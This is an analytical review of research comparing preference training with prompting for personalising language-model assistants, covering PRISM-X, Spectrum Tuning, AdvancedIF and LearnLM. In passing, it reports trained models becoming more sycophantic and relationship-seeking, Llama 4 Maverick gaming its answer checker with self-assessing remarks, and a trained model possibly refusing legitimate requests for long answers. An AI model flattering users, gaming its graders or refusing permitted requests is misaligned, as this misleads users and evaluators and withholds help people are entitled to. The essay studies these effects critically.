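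Every model's system message set a target of around 50 words per answer. At roughly six characters per word, including the space, answers averaged about 44 words for the prompted model, 51 for the generic model and 59 for the trained models. The models people preferred were the ones that exceeded the target. Participants couldn't see this instruction and could reasonably prefer a fuller answer, but following it probably reduced a model's votes, which is awkward in a test of prompting.

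The size of the prompted model mattered too, with the larger model doing worse. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, which combined two sizes of Llama (8 or 70 billion weights) with two kinds of information. The larger model's ratings were 6 points lower than the smaller one's, and its odds of being the first choice were 30% lower. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, the smaller model scored only about a point below the generic model, and the larger one about seven points below.

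Most of the penalty for "prompting" therefore comes from the 70B model. That model may have kept more closely to the word limit, or people may have disliked its style for some other reason. The experiment had no 70B model without user information, so it can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the model. The two 8B models give the fairest comparison, and the information made little difference there.

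The kind of information hardly mattered. One version of the prompt gave only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, which say little about how someone wants a question answered. The other added the person's own description of the AI behaviour they wanted, and a summary by GPT-4o of their past conversations and choices. Its ratings were less than a point higher, a difference that could easily be chance. (A footnote in the paper gives average ratings of 52 and 59 for the two kinds. That gap doesn't fit the detailed results and looks more like the one between the two model sizes.)

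Outdated descriptions are unlikely to be the reason, because 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences. The descriptions may instead have been hard to use. In the published example, a retired man writes that people are stronger when they work together, which gives a model very little to act on. GPT-4o's summary adds that he favours concise, factual answers and tends to reject verbose ones. A model that follows this summary will write shorter answers, and he would have been less likely to pick those if he chose like the other participants.

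This was a weak form of prompting. Each version had only one wording and no example answers. It told the model to tailor its tone and content but didn't turn the facts about the user into instructions. Kirk and colleagues call it a non-competitive baseline compared with the best commercial systems, and expect prompting to work better on those systems.

### How much came from tailoring

Most of the benefit of training came from the pooled ratings. The personal model was rated 5.8 points higher than the generic model, and the pooled model, which had no information about the individual, was rated 4.3 points higher. The 1.5-point difference between the two trained models was statistically significant. Their difference in the rankings was not, with the personal model having a 51% chance of placing above the pooled one.

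The personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one on all three measures after the length control, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that the codes capture something about individuals. However, the pooled model also kept its lead on two of the three, and both models had the same odds, 1.19, in the rankings. Only the first choices clearly favour the personal model after the length control.

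The small margin may understate the value of tailoring, because the pooled model's training data included the participants' own ratings. Different people ask about different things, so if participants returned to the same subjects two years later, the pooled model could have learned their preferences on those subjects without information identifying them.

Participants were unreliable judges of which model was personalised to them. After the first answer, the model they said felt most personalised was also their favourite in 79% of rounds. They later rated the pooled model 5.5 points more likely than the generic one to have knowledge of their preferences, although it had no information about them. They rated the prompted model, which did have such information, 3.9 points less likely. People seem to have mistaken good answers for personalised ones, so a survey that asks users whether a product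 feels personalised may mostly measure whether they like it.

### What else the training changed

The trained models became more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. They also became more relationship-seeking, acting more like a friend than a tool. GPT-5.4 scored these traits from 1 to 10, along with specificity, which is how concrete and tailored an answer is. Kirk and colleagues then estimated how many rating points went with each trait when the others and the length stayed the same. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of what each change contributed:

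| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per unit | Approximate contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (units of 100 characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Together these come to about 6 points of the average gap of nearly 7 between the two trained models and the two others. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking would account for about a quarter of the gap. These are correlations, and the trait scores come from a judge model, so the split is approximate. But it is plausible that people rate a model higher for agreeing with them, and DPO on those ratings would strengthen that tendency.

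Specificity is clearly worth having, but flattery and friend-like behavior may not be. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic models make people behave less prosocially and that repeated exposure to relationship-seeking models can lead to emotional attachment. Their own experiment could not measure such effects because it lasted under an hour on average. When a preference test is used to compare training with prompting, flattery and friend-like behavior can therefore count as improvements, even if no user asked for them.

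### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, self-description and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In the other, it ranked them after talking with them itself.

To measure agreement with the real person, they used Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, and if C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D are in the opposite order, then

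$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 is what guessing would produce.

| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Average τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o ordered about 61% of the pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.11 means about 56%. Guessing would get 50%. People were far from perfectly consistent, but much more consistent than that.

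The simulated results were quite accurate, however, when averaged over everyone. The version with its own conversations put all four models in the right order, and the other swapped only the two trained models, which were nearly tied. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to show which of several models is most popular, but they are a poor guide to what a particular person wants, which personalisation depends on.

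The averages were accurate partly because Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the models. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time.

The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. The simulated users praised the assistant more, wrote in polished prose, and kept to safe topics such as remote work, whereas real participants also brought up abortion and the war in Gaza. When a real user became more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic too, but when a simulated user did, the next reply tended to be less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss some side effects of training.

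### Other tests with real users

PRISM-X shows that ratings from real people can improve a small model, but it doesn't settle whether training on written profiles beats prompting. No model in the experiment combined preference training with a written profile, and none was a frontier assistant. Users can't read or edit the code learned from their ratings, and a new user has no code until they have rated enough answers. When participants scored the acceptability of six ways of personalising an AI, instructions in their own words scored highest at 76 out of 100, slightly above rating answers (73) and well above the use of demographic details (61).

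A stronger assistant can improve on its default answers without further training. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 28 volunteers. A small scoring model estimated each volunteer's tastes, such as formality and length, from 15 choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4o then revised its default answer in various styles, and the scoring model picked the revision that best matched that person's estimated tastes. On 15 further requests, volunteers preferred the personalised answer to the default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some chose it nearly every time, while others were almost indifferent. Part of the advantage may come from the revision itself, because every personalised answer was a second draft of the default.

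The same researchers used simulated users to test the system prompts that PRISM participants had written for themselves. Prompted answers beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 43% for the prompted model in PRISM-X. The models and prompts also differed, so simulation may not explain the gap. But the simulated judge saw the participant's profile, so it may have favoured answers that repeated it.

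Simulated users also favored a small trained model more than real people did. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to tailor its answers to a person using a few of their past choices. In a test with 50 people and 11 questions, the trained model won 68% of comparisons with the original Llama and 72% with a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. With simulated users, it beat the original 83% of the time, or 90% when it first wrote a description of the user and based its answer on that.

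The human test did not include a prompted model with information about the user, but the simulated test did. When the original Llama received the user's true description, it beat its own default answers in 91% of comparisons. On this measure, prompting with a written profile was as good as the best trained version. Training added the ability to infer the profile from a few choices.

Training may have more to offer for preferences that are hard to put into words, such as a preference for a particular author's style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges with graduate training in writing compared passages by human writers with passages by prompted models imitating particular authors. They preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs for quality and 72.0% for fidelity to the style. Lay judges preferred it in only 44.0% of pairs for quality and 52.7% for fidelity.

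Expert and lay judges differed on quality by 38.7 points for prompted passages and by 6.7 for passages from models fine-tuned on each author's work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) concludes that even trained writers could no longer tell the passages apart after fine-tuning, although a smaller difference between two groups of judges doesn't prove this by itself. The models also differed, since the prompted passages came from three assistants and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning this way requires separate training for every author.

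The human test closest to dedicated steerability training comes from education. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to follow teachers' instructions in the system message, such as using a motivating tone or not revealing the answer. Each SFT conversation began with a different instruction that described the teaching in it. The team avoided vague instructions because a model learns to ignore text that doesn't help it predict the answer. People then rated how well answers followed the instructions, and reinforcement learning on those ratings worked much better than SFT alone.

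For the test, education experts played students in 49 scenarios, talking with two unlabelled models given the same instructions. Other experts then compared the conversations. On average, they preferred LearnLM to the original Gemini by 13%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to GPT-4o by 31%. These figures measure strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not win rates. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) reported that an earlier Google model, LearnLM-Tutor, also did better than a prompted Gemini 1.0 on four of five criteria.

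LearnLM is good evidence that training can improve on prompting, even for one of the strongest models of its time, because LearnLM and the original Gemini had the same instructions and people judged the results. But no model was tested without instructions, and the original Gemini had no equivalent extra training. LearnLM may therefore have become a better tutor in general rather than better at following a particular teacher's wishes. Its turns were also longer, averaging 174 words to the original's 130, although the team found no clear overall link between length and perceived quality. The experts judged what would help a student, which may differ from what the student would have preferred.

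## Whether the gains last as base models improve

LearnLM followed teachers' instructions better than the Gemini model it was built on, but Google has since replaced that Gemini model several times. Dedicated steerability training changes one set of weights, so its benefit lasts only as long as those weights are worth using. Whether to repeat the training on the next base model depends on how much that model would gain, and there are two opposing predictions about this.

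The gain from steerability training may shrink towards zero, because a profile is largely an instruction and each generation of assistants follows instructions better. Janus fits this pattern. It led Mistral 7B Instruct by 0.24 points but the newer Llama 3 8B Instruct by only 0.07. The results of Castillo and colleagues fit it too, as a prompt alone steered the heavily post-trained Qwen2.5-3B far more strongly than the older Pythia.

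The other prediction is that the gain will last, because ordinary post-training reduces steerability. Post-training is everything a developer does to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, including SFT and training on people's preferences. It makes the answers that raters like more probable and other answers less probable. A user whose profile calls for one of those other answers may then find a newer assistant harder to steer than an older one.

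### Newer assistants on the same test

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several assistants follow a system message over a long conversation. Human experts wrote 507 conversations, averaging 11 turns, and gave each one a checklist of about ten requirements, such as a tone of voice or a rule about using tools. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, also trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick further to follow instructions.

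| Model | Answers that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with extra training | 51.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% |

Meta's extra training added 9.1 points, while switching to GPT-5 would have added 30.4. Google gained 7.8 points between two generations of Gemini, almost as much as Meta's training added. If Maverick and Gemini are at all comparable, a specially trained model would lose most of its advantage by falling one generation behind.

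The gaps look large partly because an answer fails if it misses a single requirement. Assuming the requirements are independent and equally hard, Maverick met about 92% of them before training and 93% after, and GPT-5 met 97%. They would then fully satisfy a profile with only four requirements about 70%, 76% and 88% of the time, respectively. The annotators also kept only conversations in which a model had failed, which would lower the scores of that model and closely related ones.

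These results favour the first prediction but don't establish it. They show that prompted models improve, but nobody gave GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro the same extra training, so they don't show whether training adds less to better models.

Improvement may also be slowing. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, scored OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that test its published rules for model behaviour. In one, the developer allows only one haiku per response and the user asks for three. GPT-4o complied with the rules in 72% of the conversations and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, but the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking reached only 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking's lead is uncertain because the margin of error is nearly 3 points and it also graded the responses. Most of the rules don't concern profiles, and OpenAI had changed some of them since it trained the older models.

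### What instruction tuning takes away

The best-known evidence for the second prediction comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B). It tests them on more than 90 tasks in which good answers vary, many of them about a particular person. For example, a model reads a description of a survey and some of a person's answers, then predicts that person's next answer.

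Of 76 accuracy comparisons, the instruction-tuned model did significantly worse in 35 and better in 7, with no clear difference in 33 (the paper's counts add up to only 75). Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers someone would prefer, which is close to what assistants are trained on. The instruction-tuned models also had an advantage because the researchers tried three prompt formats for them and kept the best.

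On eight tests of general ability, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still use examples to identify the task, but they had more trouble using them to depart from their default predictions.

Accuracy is only half of the picture. The researchers also measured loss, which for a correct answer y after earlier examples is

$$-\log p(y \mid \text{description, earlier examples})$$

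A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.6, and one that gives it 2% has a loss of 3.9. Averaging the published scores over the three families and the five multiple-choice tasks set aside for testing gives:

| Model | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.6% | 1.58 |
| Instruction-tuned | 42.7% | 3.73 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 43.5% | 1.33 |

On these five tasks, the instruction-tuned models picked the right answer as often as the pretrained ones, but they were far too confident when they were wrong. This overconfidence matters more to someone who wants to simulate a population or know how sure a prediction is than to a user who receives one answer.

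Spectrum Tuning, in the last row, is the researchers' own remedy. It trains a pretrained model on about 38,800 sequences, each seen once. A sequence usually starts with a description and continues with examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs, such as a person's answers. Compared with the pretrained model, accuracy on multiple-choice tasks improved in 3 of 15 comparisons, fell in 2 and stayed about the same in 10. Loss on the same tasks was lower in 14 of 15, but on free-text tasks it was the same in 28 of 33. So training on varied human data mostly preserved the pretrained model's steerability and seldom improved it, except that the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

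In a side experiment, Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum tuning to instruction-tuned models instead of base models. The training reduced their multiple-choice loss from 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models to 1.08 times. Evidently, a modest amount of further training could recover most of what the models had lost in instruction tuning.

The other experiment is close to a matched control. The researchers trained pretrained models on either 3,900 sequences of the varied human data or 3,900 sequences in the same format about ordinary questions of knowledge and ability. Multiple-choice loss was 1.03 times the standard result in both cases, and accuracy and free-text loss were also nearly equal. The human data helped models reproduce the spread of opinion in a group and write more varied outputs, but most of the gain in steering by example seems to have come from practice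 with the format.

All of this steering relied mainly on examples. In the main test, the model always saw a description and at least one earlier answer, and on some tasks it saw more than 20. A user who writes a profile supplies only a description, and the ranking was very different when models had nothing else. On 22 writing tasks with a description but no examples, instruction-tuned models produced valid output more than 70% of the time, Spectrum-tuned models more than 60%, and pretrained models less than 20%. The instruction-tuned models followed the description, although they repeated themselves a great deal.

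Spectrum-tuned models also often missed specific demands such as "In five words" when they answered ordinary chat requests, and the programmer who wants "the code and nothing else" is making the same kind of demand. *Spectrum Tuning* is therefore good evidence that ordinary post-training can narrow a model, but weak evidence that such training makes a model worse at following a written profile.

### Training towards one side

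*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) directly tested steering by description. It used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. The questions cover six values, including individualism versus collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

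For each value, they trained one copy of a model to choose answers from one end and another copy to choose from the other. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO and reinforcement learning on one model each. At intervals they stopped and put three kinds of question to the model:

- The default question gave the two answers and no hint of which to prefer.
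- The steering question described one end of the value and told the model to answer accordingly, even against its own inclination.
- The recognition question gave the same description but only asked which answer expressed it.

A model passed on steering or recognition only if it got both ends right. The researchers kept two whole topics, work and family, out of the training. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 on questions it had not seen:

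| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers match the requested side (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

(The 50% is the result of averaging the two opposite copies.)

On multiple-choice questions, one-sided training almost completely removed the model's ability to take the other side. The loss was as great on work and family, which were not in the training set, as on the topics that were. It grew with more training and with weaker limits on how far the model could move from its starting point. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini stayed above 80% on steering under the strictest limit but fell below 25% under the loosest.

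The loss was much milder when the model wrote its own answers. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated them on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 means arguing fully for the requested side. When the model was asked to argue for the side that training opposed, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so it still argued for that side, but less firmly. Most people use an assistant to write rather than to choose between two options, so 5.12 is probably a better guide to the practical damage than 0.9%.

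Dierking and colleagues examined whether steering failed because the models were unable to follow the other side or because they were in effect refusing to. Only a small share of the failures looked like refusal, where the model recognised the right answer but didn't give it. In most failures, the model didn't recognise the right answer either, so the researchers conclude that the models mainly could no longer identify which answer matched the description.

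That may be too strong. Someone who guessed at random would get both ends right 25% of the time, so 11% and 0.9% can't come from confusion alone. The models habitually chose the trained side whenever they saw the two options, whatever the question. They could still write in favour of the other side, which suggests they understood it. Before training, Llama also followed both sides on more questions than it recognised both sides on, so steering doesn't require recognition as this test measures it.

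To repair the damaged models, Dierking and colleagues ran SFT on correctly answered recognition questions for both sides, with no steering instructions. Steering rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of updates, and most models kept the default that the earlier training had given them. The exception was one copy that chose its trained side only 35% of the time afterwards. The researchers point out that recognition and steering questions have similar wording, so practice on a closely related task may explain part of the repair.

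The repair also had side effects. Seven of the twelve repaired models put less than 20% of their probability on the two answer letters. The other five put at least half there, and steering averaged 95% in those models. About 13% of the written answers were invalid, and the rate for one model was 79%.

### How much one-sided training resembles the real thing

No developer trains an assistant on one end of a single value, and Dierking and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't describe deployed models. Ordinary preference training can still have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If raters prefer answer a to answer b, training with a reward r ideally changes the odds between them to

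$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)]}$$

where π₀ is the model before training and a larger β lets it move further. Suppose the answers start out equally likely and a's reward is higher by 0.1. With β at 5, the model chooses a 62% of the time, and with β at 50, more than 99%. A slight preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit.

In the experiment, disagreement among raters did little to keep the model from favouring the majority's side. When 75% of the preference labels favoured one side, the reward model scored that side higher on almost every question. Under the strongest training, the model chose the majority's side 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55% majority, it chose that side 70% of the time.

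A fixed default harms someone with a profile only if the profile can't override it, and two details of the experiment support the first prediction here. Llama 3.1 followed both sides on 88% of the questions before the one-sided training, so its earlier training had narrowed it at most slightly on these values. The repair also needed little data. Fewer than 260 questions per value, each in four versions, made about a thousand short examples, which a developer could easily mix into ordinary post-training.

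However, each repair used questions about the same value that the earlier training had distorted, so the experiment doesn't show that repairing one value restores the others. To protect every value and taste that users might write into a profile, a developer would need to train on a broad, varied collection of descriptions with matching answers, which would itself be dedicated steerability training.

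A smaller version of the experiment also shows that some models have more to gain from training. It used American survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Before any training, the model could answer as either group on only 46% of the political questions. One-sided training lowered this to 31%, and the repair raised it to 66%. The released model therefore had considerable room to improve on political identity, and a little training achieved part of that improvement.

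### What developers already train for

Leading developers train their assistants to be steerable, at least to some extent. Meta did so with Llama 3 and went further in its experiment with Llama 4 Maverick. For that extra training, He and colleagues used requests written by people, a model that turned each request into a checklist, and another model that checked the answers. They used thousands of expert checklists to build the first model and about 19,000 prompts to build the second. Maverick still exploited the checker at first by adding remarks to its answers about how well they met all the requirements. Few teams outside a large company could repeat this process for each new base model.

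OpenAI trains its models towards a public description of how they should behave, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Most matters of style, including tone, depth, format and point of view, are defaults that users and developers can change. A model may adjust its tone to hints in the conversation, but should depart from its usual standards of truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as described.

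The same document gives a small example of guidance becoming unnecessary. OpenAI used to tell its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but they now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. OpenAI doubts that all guidance will become unnecessary, because a more intelligent model still can't work out which values people want it to follow. A written profile supplies some of that information, whether or not the model has had steerability training.

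Anthropic also lists benefiting operators and users among its aims for Claude, but such an aim is weak evidence of how much a model is trained with profiles.

Even a recent assistant can improve with more steerability training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts, such as a system message that allows only "yes" or "no" and a user who tries to get a longer reply. A short program, rather than a judge model, checked the answers. The score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 on a separate test of following system messages, and from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages.

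The training lowered the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model from 0.71 to 0.66. It may also have taught the model the wrong behavior for some profiles, because a model that always puts the system message first would refuse a request for a long answer from someone whose profile specifies short ones.

In practice, the choice is therefore between relying on the general steerability training a developer has already done and adding a further round aimed at profiles. As developers do more general steerability training, a specialist model's advantage should shrink, even if steerability training works as well as ever. This also complicates the case for the first prediction, since newer assistants may follow profiles better because of this training rather than their general ability.

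### The test that would settle it

To decide between the predictions, someone would have to apply one training recipe to successive generations of a model family and see what happens to the gain. For generation g, let T<sub>g</sub> be the version trained on profiles and P<sub>g</sub> the developer's own assistant with a strong prompt. The advantage of training is

$$A_g = Q(T_g) - Q(P_g)$$

where Q is the average score for fitting a profile. If better assistants make the training redundant, A should fall towards zero from one generation to the next. If post-training keeps narrowing them, it should stay level or rise.

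No published study seems to have tested whether the gains last as base models improve. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It used one reinforcement-learning recipe to teach models from several families and sizes to reason about which instructions take priority. The recipe improved results consistently, by about 20 points where instructions conflicted. A recipe that works across families and sizes may well work across generations too, but testing this would require following one family over time and using profiles rather than conflicting instructions.

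A comparison across generations of base models should keep model size roughly constant and use the same test profiles and judges. The profiles also need to be new, because the Janus data have been public since 2024 and a recent base model may have seen them in pretraining, which would look like progress in following profiles. If the advantage of steerability training shrinks, a matched control for each generation would show whether training on profiles helps less or only the developer's assistant has improved.

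Training every base model on the same answers would give the cleanest comparison, but it might put newer models at a disadvantage. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Llama 3.1 8B fit personas less well after SFT on existing advice data than it did with a plain prompt. A newer model could likewise get worse by imitating answers from 2024. The tester should therefore run the recipe twice, once with the original answers and once with answers from a current model.

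The results may well differ by type of profile. Prompted assistants may soon handle length, format and level of detail so well that training adds nothing, while training may still help with opposed values or an unusual personal style. A single average could hide this difference, so each type should have its own curve. The curves should also show the room left below the maximum score, because it limits A.

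A lasting advantage still has to pay for itself each time. Let C be the cost of retraining, n the number of requests the model answers before its replacement, v the value of one extra point on one answer, and s the saving per request if the trained model needs a shorter prompt or fewer attempts. Repeating the training is worthwhile when

$$n\,(vA_g + s) > C$$

As an invented example, suppose retraining costs $30,000 and makes each request half a cent cheaper. If the model answers a million requests, the improvement must be worth at least 2.5 cents per answer to break even. If a better base model arrives after 500,000 requests, the improvement must be worth at least 5.5 cents per answer.

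Computation may be a minor part of C for a small model. Janus took only a day or two of GPU time, and a team can reuse its profiles and perhaps its answers. Checking takes people's time in every generation, because earlier results don't show whether training has made the new model more sycophantic or worse at ordinary requests. Retraining also causes a delay. If a new base model comes out every six months and a team needs two months to retrain and test, its trained model is up to date for only four months of every six. During the other two, its users must choose between the last generation's trained model and the new assistant with a good prompt.
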